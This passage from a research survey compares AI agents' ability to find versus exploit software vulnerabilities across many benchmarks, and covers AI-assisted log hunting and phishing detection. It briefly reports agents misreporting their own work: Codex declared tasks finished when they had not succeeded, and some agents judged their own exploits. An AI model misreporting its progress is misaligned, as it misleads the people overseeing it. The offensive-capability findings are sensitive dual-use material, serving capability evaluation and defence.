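| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

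Every agent did far better when it knew what the flaw was. But Detect tests exploiting as well as finding, because an agent that points to the right line and explains the problem gets no credit without a working exploit. The difference between the first two columns therefore shows how much a description of the flaw helps an attacker, but is weak evidence of whether the agents could recognise the flaw.

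Zhang and colleagues also tried two intermediate levels of information, giving the agent either the CWE class alone or the class and the title of the original report. Knowing the class raised the total rewards for successful Detect attempts across all eight agents from $9,700 to $18,705. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that found it, and a single large reward can shift them a lot. An agent without this hint could try the CWE classes one after another, since there are fewer than 1,000. Wrong guesses would cost money but would not produce false alarms, because only a working exploit counts.

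The scores also depend on the agent running the model and on how often the model refuses. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, o3 solved five Detect tasks, but it solved none in the researchers' own agent. It refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI, and a refusal counts the same as a failed attempt.

### Giving the agent the flaw

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 70 web systems with known vulnerabilities for agents to probe. An agent first had to name the vulnerability by its number in a public catalogue. If it failed, the researchers supplied the number. Either way, the agent then had to produce the expected effect, such as gaining control of the machine.

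The study's main result is that agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws but found only about 50%. The agents that reached 90% had a library of exploit templates and those that found 50% did not, so the fair comparison is within each half of this table. The table covers 50 of the flaws, and all five agents used Gemini 3 Pro.

| Agent | Found, no library | Exploited, no library | Found, with library | Exploited, with library |
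|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the library, only Hexstrike-AI was clearly better at exploiting flaws than finding them. With the library, no agent exploited more flaws than it found, and four exploited fewer. Yu and colleagues also counted 51 cases in which an agent without the library failed to name a flaw but exploited it once it had the catalogue number. These cases are better evidence for the study's conclusion. They show that agents can exploit some flaws they can't find, at least when finding means giving the exact catalogue number.

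*AgentXploit* (2026) compares the two skills more cleanly, using 72 vulnerabilities in software for building AI agents. The system got credit for finding a flaw if it reported how input an attacker controls reaches a dangerous operation, and it didn't have to exploit the flaw. In a separate test, it received a correct description of the flaw and had to build the exploit. It found 71.8% of the flaws, exploited 88.0% of those described to it, and both found and exploited 59.3% without help.

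The finding score measures only recall. When the researchers checked all five of the system's reports on one project, two were false alarms.

They also ran Codex on the same flaws, and its failures show another way poor judging can hold back an attacker. In 92 of 216 runs, Codex declared the job finished when it hadn't succeeded, and in 88 of those it still had budget left. With a larger budget and instructions to keep going, its success rate rose from 38.4% to about 46%.

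Searching is also a large part of the difficulty in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), where most agents improved substantially at attacking websites once they had the address of the vulnerable page.

### How far an agent gets with a known flaw

Two benchmarks from May 2026 skip the search for flaws and measure what an agent can do with a known one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the change that repaired it, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 steps at five levels.

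Programs check every step without relying on a model's opinion. To check a crash, they run the agent's input on the flawed and repaired versions and compare the results. To check control over memory, they use values randomized on every run, so an agent can't pass by printing an expected answer.

| Level | Steps | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
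| Triggering the flaw | 3 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Controlling memory inside V8's protected area | 4 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Reaching memory outside that area | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking control of the program | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give the number of flaws, out of 41, for which the model completed at least one step at that level in its best of three runs. None of these models reached the final step, running code of its own choosing, although Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview did for 18 flaws.

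Results at the second level may understate what the models understood, because the automatic checks can miss flaws that make V8 produce wrong instructions without causing a memory error. GPT-5.5 reached the third level on 13 flaws, and on 22 when the researchers reminded it to keep working and submit what it had. The same reminders halved Gemini's number, partly because technical errors cut short more of its runs.

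Epoch AI summarises ExploitBench results as the average share of steps completed, so a model that triggered every flaw but never gained any control could score 5/16, or 31%.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, starts one stage later, giving the agent the code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (193). The agent must run code with privileges it shouldn't have and prove this by retrieving a secret. Another AI agent reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the supplied flaw. Experts also labelled 58 runs, and one AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

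With common defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12. When the researchers switched the defences back on, GPT-5.5 could still complete 21 of its 120. Even the best agents failed on more than four in five flaws, although they didn't have to find or trigger the flaws themselves.

Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit, because the benchmark doesn't have a known exploit for every task. Gemini often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. Failed attempts by other agents cannot confirm that judgment, because of the asymmetry Herley described.

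Agents also retrieved the secret by exploiting flaws other than the one supplied. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of the 210 cases where it obtained the secret. Usually an agent noticed a more useful flaw near the original. Occasionally it gave up on the supplied flaw and searched the program for a new one. For these tasks, finding and exploiting another flaw was apparently easier than exploiting the supplied one.

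### Finding the flaw and then stalling

In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to obtain a secret text. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested two agents on 28 challenges from competitions held after the models' training data ended. An agent had three one-hour attempts to retrieve a randomly generated secret. For each failed run, two experts read the logs and identified the last stage the agent had completed.

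| Stage reached | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex CLI (GPT-5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Showed that it could be triggered | 26 | 26 |
| Learned where the program keeps things in memory | 15 | 18 |
| Gained controlled access to memory | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

Most failures came at the third stage. Operating systems place a program's contents at random memory addresses each time it runs, so an attacker who can trigger a flaw may still not know which addresses to target. The agents often tried to go directly from the flaw to the final goal without finding those addresses. In other cases, triggering the flaw damaged the program's memory, and the agent repeated the same approach without recognising why it had failed.

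This gap between finding and exploiting varied with the time and information the agents had. Doubling the time limit raised the number of solved challenges from 11 to 16 for Claude Code and from 16 to 23 for Codex CLI. On eight of the hardest challenges, giving the agents the logs of their own failed attempts raised the success rate per attempt from 2% to 26%.

The high finding rate is less impressive than it looks, because competition programs are small and known to contain a flaw, so an agent never has to decide whether the code has one. Fujiwara and colleagues warn that in larger software, finding the flaw may be harder than exploiting it.

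### Forescout's tests a year apart

The security company Forescout tested more than 50 models on four small tasks between February and April 2025. Two tasks required finding a specific flaw in about 350 lines of code, and the other two required writing a working exploit for a small program. The failure rates were 48% and 55% on the finding tasks, and 66% and 93% on the exploit tasks. When Forescout repeated the tasks in 2026 with eight newer models, all eight found both flaws, four built the easier exploit and two built the harder one.

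These figures exaggerate the progress, because the 2025 group included many small models and unreliable services advertised to criminals, while Forescout chose the 2026 models from the stronger ones. Leading commercial models changed mainly in how independently they worked. In 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all built the easier exploit, but with a researcher guiding them. In 2026, the agents worked alone. Anthropic's and Google's succeeded, and OpenAI's refused both exploit tasks.

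Open-weight models changed more. The DeepSeek and Qwen models in the comparison failed both finding tasks in 2025, and their much larger successors passed both in 2026. The successors also found the flaw in the easier exploit task and could crash the program but couldn't take control of it.

Forescout then gave the eight models an old version of OpenNDS, software that runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks. The company knew of serious flaws in this version and had removed some of the more obvious ones. Each model had five attempts to find a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the device.

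| Model | Exploits built, out of 2 | Runs that found a real flaw, out of 5 | Runs that reported a wrong one, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 (refused) | 0 | 1 |

All eight models had found both flaws in short passages of code, but only five of their 40 runs on the whole program found an exploitable flaw of the requested kind. In 28 runs, the model reported something that did not qualify. One of the five successful runs found a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed.

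### Why the results point in different directions

The chance that an agent breaks into a program unaided is a product:

chance of success = chance of finding the flaw × chance of exploiting a flaw it has found

Two benchmarks can have nearly the same overall result for opposite reasons. In the first full run of *AgentXploit*, the system failed on 29 of 72 flaws. It missed 20 and found the other nine but couldn't exploit them.

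| Test | Found | Exploited, of those found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, Codex CLI | 26 of 28 (93%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 57% |
| AgentXploit, first run | 52 of 72 (72%) | 43 of 52 (83%) | 60% |

The competition programs are small but well defended, so finding the flaw is easy and exploiting it takes many steps. In AgentXploit, the flaw is somewhere in a large project, but an attacker who understands it often needs only a few more steps to exploit it. Searching whole applications remains hard for fairly recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 found 23.1% of the 132 flaws in the benchmark from *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which covers flaws in the rules that applications are supposed to enforce.

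Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, show that the answer can change even within one kind of software. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 vulnerabilities from past security audits. For detection, an agent reads the code and reports the flaws it finds, earning credit for each known one. For exploitation, it must drain money from contracts on a test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, while the best detection score was 45.6%. OpenAI points out that an agent trying to steal money has a clear sign of when to stop, while agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one.

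Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, got the opposite result on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 exploitation attempts succeeded. Peng and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is not the main obstacle.

I don't think the two results conflict as much as that suggests. The new exploitation task gave no hints, so agents had to find the flaw as well, then make a profit on a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. In the original benchmark, hints raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in working out what to attack. Older flaws may also have appeared in the models' training data.

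Whether detection and exploitation always improve together matters to a developer who wants to remove one ability and keep the other. Scores for the two are not on a common scale, but comparing two models on the same task is fair. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on past attacks against smart contracts. In the detection task, the agent had to name the faulty function and the type of flaw. In the exploitation task, it was told both and earned points according to its profit on a copy of the blockchain.

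| Model | Detection | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% |

Gemini was much better than DeepSeek at detection and much worse at exploitation, so skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. The models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the difference. Forescout's results show a similar reversal, though on far fewer attempts. DeepSeek v3.2 found a real flaw in OpenNDS but built no exploit, while Kimi K2.5 built both exploits but found no real flaws.

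Neither benchmark shows that a model good at finding flaws can also recognise sound code. Huang and colleagues had agents name the flaw in contracts that attackers had already robbed, so "no flaw" was never the right answer. Their repair task did test whether agents could leave legitimate behaviour alone. Gemini's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also let all the legitimate transactions through.

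## Recognising attacks in logs, messages and malware

Someone looking for an attack has only the traces it left, such as log entries, an email or a record of what a suspicious file did when it ran, whereas a reviewer looking for a flaw in a program can usually read all of the code. Attackers try to leave few traces and to make those look ordinary. Harmless activity can also look hostile. An administrator who resets fifty passwords in one night may produce much the same log entries as an attacker.

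The logs may also lack the evidence that a judge needs. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used published reports to simulate 56 intrusions, with 16.4 million log records in total, and defined which combinations of records would prove each of the attacker's actions. In their main tests, the full logs contained enough evidence to prove 97.3% of the actions, but the network logs alone contained enough to prove only 37.3%.

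### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and a judge has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million events, 100 are hostile and 999,900 are harmless. The judge flags 99 of the hostile events and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

An analyst would have to read about a hundred alerts to find one real one. Better recall hardly helps, while fewer false alarms help a great deal:

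| Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alerts per million events | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

A rate of one attack in 10,000 is realistic. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a real security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, where only 0.01% of network alerts were true attacks. A tool had already flagged these events as suspicious.

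Defenders can improve these odds by combining evidence. If the judge above requires two independent signs of an attack before raising an alert, its false-alarm rate falls to 1% × 1% = 0.01%, while its recall falls only to 98%, so about half of its alerts are real. In practice the signs are rarely independent, because a single harmless event, such as the administrator's busy night, may produce both.

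### Hunting without a lead

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) report the most discouraging test of language models. They took recordings of 106 attack procedures, shifted the times, changed the names and placed them in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. An agent queries a database and has to submit the exact times of the malicious events. To pass, it must find at least half of those events for every tactic, a category of attacker goals such as stealing passwords.

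In the April 2026 paper, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, then published results for 11 models, and none passed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events in these runs but had a "coverage" of 0.46. GPT-5 found 2.24% and had a coverage of 0.17.

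News reports often quote the 46% without the 4.49%. Jacobs, in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's scores for individual tactics ranged from 25% to 63%. If those scores were the shares of all malicious events it found, the overall share could not be as low as 4.49%. The coverage score is probably more lenient, perhaps because an agent gets credit for an attack step after finding only some of its records.

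The score that matters depends on the defender's purpose. If an attack leaves 50 records and an agent has an independent 4% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one 87% of the time. If the agent doesn't also raise constant false alarms, that could be enough to alert the defender to the attack, but not enough to work out which machines the attacker reached.

The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which are publicly shared patterns for spotting suspicious log entries. A simple program that ran the same rules would presumably score very well, although it couldn't attack anything. The rules also have gaps, so an agent may have received no credit for correctly flagging some hostile entries.

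At least some of the failures occurred because agents stopped searching too soon. Each agent could make 50 queries, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they treated the task as finished. Like the agents that looked for flaws in smart contracts, they had no clear sign of when to stop.

Simbian, which sells security agents, argues in its announcement that models need extra software of the kind it sells. It reports 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but that figure means little without knowing what share of the cases were attacks. In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, concludes that defence is harder than attack. The benchmark does not establish this, because it tested only defence.

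### Following a lead

Models do better when they are given a starting point. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional company with 57 tables of logs and eight simulated attacks. The agent receives an alert and a question, such as one about the identifier of an account involved in a later stage of the attack, and has to search the tables for the answer.

A correct answer scores 1 point. A wrong answer can still score 0.4 if it contains the last finding before the correct answer, 0.16 if it contains the one before that, and so on. The best published score, from Claude Opus 4.5, is 0.606, so the model fully solved at most about 61% of the 589 test questions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.293. These models are all several releases old, and scores had been rising quickly.

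Wu and colleagues also changed what GPT-4o could search, which helps to separate the possible causes of failure:

| Tables available to GPT-4o | Logs from one attack | Logs from all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o knew equally much about attacks in every case, yet its score rose by about three quarters when the researchers took away the raw logs. Part of the reason is that they had built the questions from the alerts. Still, the original score was clearly not the limit of what the model knew. The amount of log data mattered less than its kind, since adding the rest of the 44 days lowered the scores only modestly. (The questions often mentioned a time, which made the longer period easier to search.)

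Skill at querying the database seems to matter a great deal. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully had a correlation of 0.86 with the score, although a stronger model is likely to be better at both. GPT-4o-mini's score also rose, from 0.165 to 0.290, when Wu and colleagues added notes on using the alert tables as a guide. The notes described how analysts search, which is a different skill from carrying out an attack.

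*APTInvestBench* divides the failures into finer categories. An agent receives three leads, one from the intrusion and two from harmless activity, and writes a report that cites individual log records. In one simulated intrusion, a web server program created a malicious page. The log record of the new file may identify its creator only by a number, in which case the agent needs a second record that links the number to the program. With full logs, about 70% of the provable actions take at least two records to prove.

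Wang and colleagues multiply three shares:

actions proved in the report ÷ all actions = (provable from the logs ÷ all) × (evidence retrieved ÷ provable) × (evidence cited ÷ retrieved)

Missing logs reduce the share of actions that can be proved, poor searching reduces the share for which the agent retrieves enough evidence, and failing to use retrieved evidence reduces the share for which it cites enough. On average, 11 models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions and cited enough for 25.0%. In one run, an agent without network logs queried a missing web log and never retrieved the records about the malicious page, although they were still available.

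The last share comes closest to measuring recognition, because the records were already in the agent's search results. But an agent could leave out a record because it missed its importance, read only a preview, or described the action correctly but cited one record where two were needed. The scores are also a form of recall, so they don't fall when an agent wrongly includes harmless activity in the attack.

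Newer models have improved at searching. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions, compared with 16.4% from just looking up the three leads. This task is easier than Simbian's, so the difference between 80.3% and Simbian's 4.49% doesn't measure progress.

### Long inputs and strict scoring

Input length may not be the main problem. *HIDBench* (2026) cuts the logs into sections around each attack, so that they fit into a model's input with some of the surrounding harmless activity. Nine models still performed much worse on some datasets than on others.

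In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) tested how input length affects malware analysis. The team from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran malicious Windows programs in an isolated system and recorded the programs' behaviour. Models then answered 609 multiple-choice questions about the recordings and got 23–34% right. Some recordings were too long for some models to read in full, but shortening them barely changed the scores. Either the models could already find the relevant parts, or they answered partly from general knowledge and made little use of the recording.

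The strict marking makes the low scores look worse than they are. A question could have up to ten options, several of them correct, and a model got credit only if it chose exactly the right set. On a ten-option question, a model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Random guessing would have scored 0.63%.

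In a second test, models answered 588 questions about published reports on attackers and their methods. They got 43–53% right when given the reports as images and 5–10 percentage points more when given the same reports as text. Some of their errors therefore came from difficulty reading the images rather than a lack of knowledge about attacks.

Reasoning models gained less on these tests than they do in mathematics or programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained them to reason about security. The smaller gain is the best evidence in these tests for missing knowledge, but it is indirect, and the tests predate Claude 4 and GPT-5.

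Every recording in the malware test came from a malicious program, so the models never had to identify a harmless one. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* also criticises the multiple-choice format, because real analysts sort through many alerts and decide when to stop or ask for help. (SentinelOne sells security software, too.) *OrgForge-IT* (2026) makes a similar criticism and instead has models look for malicious insiders in 51 days of simulated company records.

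### Writing and recognising phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a link or giving away information. Fred Heiding and colleagues studied language models at both writing and detecting such emails in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for personalised emails that AI produced on its own, and 56% for those it produced with a person's help.

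Heiding and colleagues asked five models to identify the intention behind 20 phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised all 20, including some that had fooled people. This is a strong result for 2024, but it measures only recall. With 20 emails, a model with a true recall of 85% would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

The 54% and the 100% can't show which ability was greater, because the first depends on how easily people click and the second on how readily a model flags messages as suspicious. However, the models recognised attacks that people missed, apparently from the text alone.

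An equivalent experiment for malicious code would have the same models write malware and distinguish other malware from harmless programs. *CyberSOCEval* covers only part of the second task, because the models it tests interpret programs already known to be malicious.

### The same models on attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on attack and on investigation. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 capture-the-flag challenges. In the investigation test, the agent searches security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. These questions come from a public competition, so the researchers also ran some models without tools, giving them only the questions and the answers to earlier ones.

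| Model | Attack challenges solved | Investigation points | Investigation points without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 88.4% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.1% | 75.2% | – |

GPT-5.5 was better at attacking, and Claude Opus 4.8 was better at investigating by 13 points. Claude Opus 4.8's lead was just as large without the logs, so the results may not show that attacking and investigating are separate skills. Claude Opus 4.8 may have remembered or guessed more of the answers.

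GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored low on attacks because they refused to carry them out. Fable refused all 117 attempts and Sol refused 106. In a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% of the challenges. Fable's results show that a company can release a model that investigates attacks but refuses to carry them out. Memory explains little of Fable's investigation score. It is still unclear from these results whether Fable would investigate as well if it lost the ability to attack.

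The last two models give a better comparison, because neither refused much and both attack scores apply a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt.

DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more than twice as many attack challenges as GPT-5.4 Mini, but the two scored almost the same in the investigation. This suggests that a model can investigate attacks fairly well with much less skill at carrying them out. However, this comparison covers only two models, and Kassianik and colleagues did not report how many questions either could answer without the logs.

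Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the share of attack challenges it solved from 76.1% to 86.4%, but its investigation score stayed at 73.0%. Kassianik and colleagues argue that an attacker can use extra attempts to recover from false starts, while an investigator who has missed the key clue often only runs more searches.

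## Released models that find flaws better than they exploit them

Models from different companies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one is better at attacking and another at investigating. Anthropic's 2026 models are easier to compare because the same company built them all and gave them the same security tests. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Its Mythos models are better at attacking, and it limits access to them. If Opus 5 could find flaws as well as Mythos 5 but not exploit them, that would suggest that developers can separate the two abilities simply by leaving exploit writing out of the training.

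Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains "substantially behind" at turning them into real threats.

### How Anthropic measured finding and exploiting

The claim rests mainly on a test called OSS-Fuzz, named after a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of varied input until something breaks. Anthropic took about 830 entry points, the places where a fuzzer sends its input, from 228 projects. The model gets an entry point but no hint about any flaw. It has to find a flaw and exploit it as fully as it can. Scores range from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for a full exploit.

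The second test, Firefox 147, starts at a later stage. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found in that version of the browser. It works on the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs without its usual sandbox, and has to copy a secret file to another folder. Each trial starts from one group of crashes, but the model decides which crash to develop. There are five trials per group, or 250 in all. A model earns half a point for controlling the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values the processor is working on, and a full point for a working exploit.

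Anthropic switched off its filters for both tests, so the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than their refusals. The table adds Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, and results from ExploitBench, the benchmark of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
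| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: at least half a point | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | – |
| Firefox 147: full exploits, out of 250 | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, out of 410 | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

On OSS-Fuzz, the numbers of targets that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 crashed differ by only about five. Mythos 5 built 13 full exploits and Opus 5 built 4, but these counts are small. If the two models were equally skilled, a split of 17 exploits at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

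The Firefox results are clearer. Opus 5 nearly always succeeded at least partly, but only 60% of its successes were full exploits (131 of 218), compared with 98% for Mythos 5 (221 of 225) and 13% for Opus 4.8 (22 of 172).

However, the 250 trials are not 250 separate problems. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that after Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, the model built a full exploit in only 4.4% of trials, down from about 72%. It still got at least partway in 85.2%. A gap of 90 exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore reflect a difference in skill on very few bugs.

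### A crash is not a verdict

Anthropic reads both tests as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Firefox 147 doesn't measure this skill, because it gives the model the crashes. Half a point on that test means the model has taken the first steps of an exploit.

On OSS-Fuzz the model has to find a flaw, but it proves this by producing a crashing input, which is generation. The test therefore compares a short generation task with a long one. A model that found the crash by trying many inputs would score as well as one that understood the code. All of the entry points also have known crashing inputs, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise code without flaws, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

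The near tie may also reflect a ceiling on the test. Three models with quite different exploit scores all caused crashes on 79–80% of targets, and the model with the highest exploit score caused slightly fewer than the other two. Perhaps the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for any current model in the time allowed. In that case, Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at finding flaws without scoring much higher on this test.

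These models seem to find flaws in large part by trying things out. The Decoder describes an evaluation of Mythos Preview by the security company XBOW, in which removing access to the running system hurt the model's results more than removing the source code, even on benchmarks where the flaw was purely in the code. A model that had lost the ability to construct attacks might therefore also get worse at finding flaws.

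Firefox 147 includes one judging task, choosing which crash is worth developing into an exploit. Mythos Preview probably did this well. Its trials started from 50 different groups of crashes, yet most of its full exploits depended on the two easiest bugs, so it seems to have recognised which bugs were the most dangerous and switched to them. It also built exploits from four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 relied on one. But a good choice earns no credit if the model can't exploit the bug, so a model that judged severity well and exploited badly would look like one that did both badly.

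### Exploit writing rose anyway

Opus 5 writes many more full exploits than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both, so leaving out that training does not seem to be enough to keep exploit writing down. Full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench. The low starting counts exaggerate the relative gains, but the Firefox exploit rate also rose by 44 percentage points, slightly more than the 41-point rise in crashes on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in capability.

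Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5 when it had the least to choose. It built 75% as many exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which supplies a specific flaw and its fix. It built 59% as many on Firefox, where the model selects a crash from a collection, and 31% as many on OSS-Fuzz, where it has to find the flaw itself. The tests use different software and the OSS-Fuzz counts are tiny, but some of Opus 5's weakness could be in judging which flaws are promising rather than in building exploits.

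Time mattered as well. On ExploitGym, which supplies a crashing input and asks for a working exploit, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours, as the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, points out. Mythos 5 apparently makes better use of a long attempt. (In Anthropic's runs, each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Given how unreliable models can be about their own work, a separate judge would have been better.)

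The UK government's AI Security Institute found hardly any gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. In each, an agent starts with network access and has to reach a goal such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

- In "The Last Ones", a company network, Opus 5 reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts, which the institute considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
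- "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average.
- "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

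These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Getting through them takes planning and persistence, but much less of the skill needed to turn an obscure memory error into control of a browser. The institute's results and Anthropic's can therefore both be right. They also show that a model's weakness in exploit development might give little protection, since an attacker facing a badly secured network may never need a new exploit.

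The simulations are easier than real networks in one important way, because nobody acts on the alarms. The simulated network in CyScenarioBench does respond to attacks. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its nine challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

### Did the Mythos models have cyber training?

The comparison is evidence about the effect of withholding cyber training only if Mythos 5 had such training. Anthropic has stated that Opus 5 did not, but neither the launch post nor the cyber chapter of the Opus 5 system card states that Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos 5.1 mentions public web text, other datasets, synthetic data and later training as an assistant, which is too general to settle the question.

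SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap as deliberate. In the launch post, Anthropic says only that it avoided cyber training, that Opus 5 improved at cyber tasks anyway, and that Opus 5 is still behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. It doesn't say that avoiding cyber training caused Opus 5 to lag at exploitation.

Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, so the two should be closer at writing exploits if that depended only on general ability. This gives some reason to suspect a difference in training. But Opus 5 sells for half the price of Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter filters. Opus 5 may therefore be a smaller model, and long exploits may require something that most general tests do not measure.

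An older pair of models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, shows that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws can appear without any announced attempt to create it. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws that the model had itself found in Firefox. It ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and later reported two successes. This is the clearest case of a model finding flaws it could rarely exploit, because the flaws were its own discoveries. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview then built 181 working exploits and gained control of the registers in 29 more trials.

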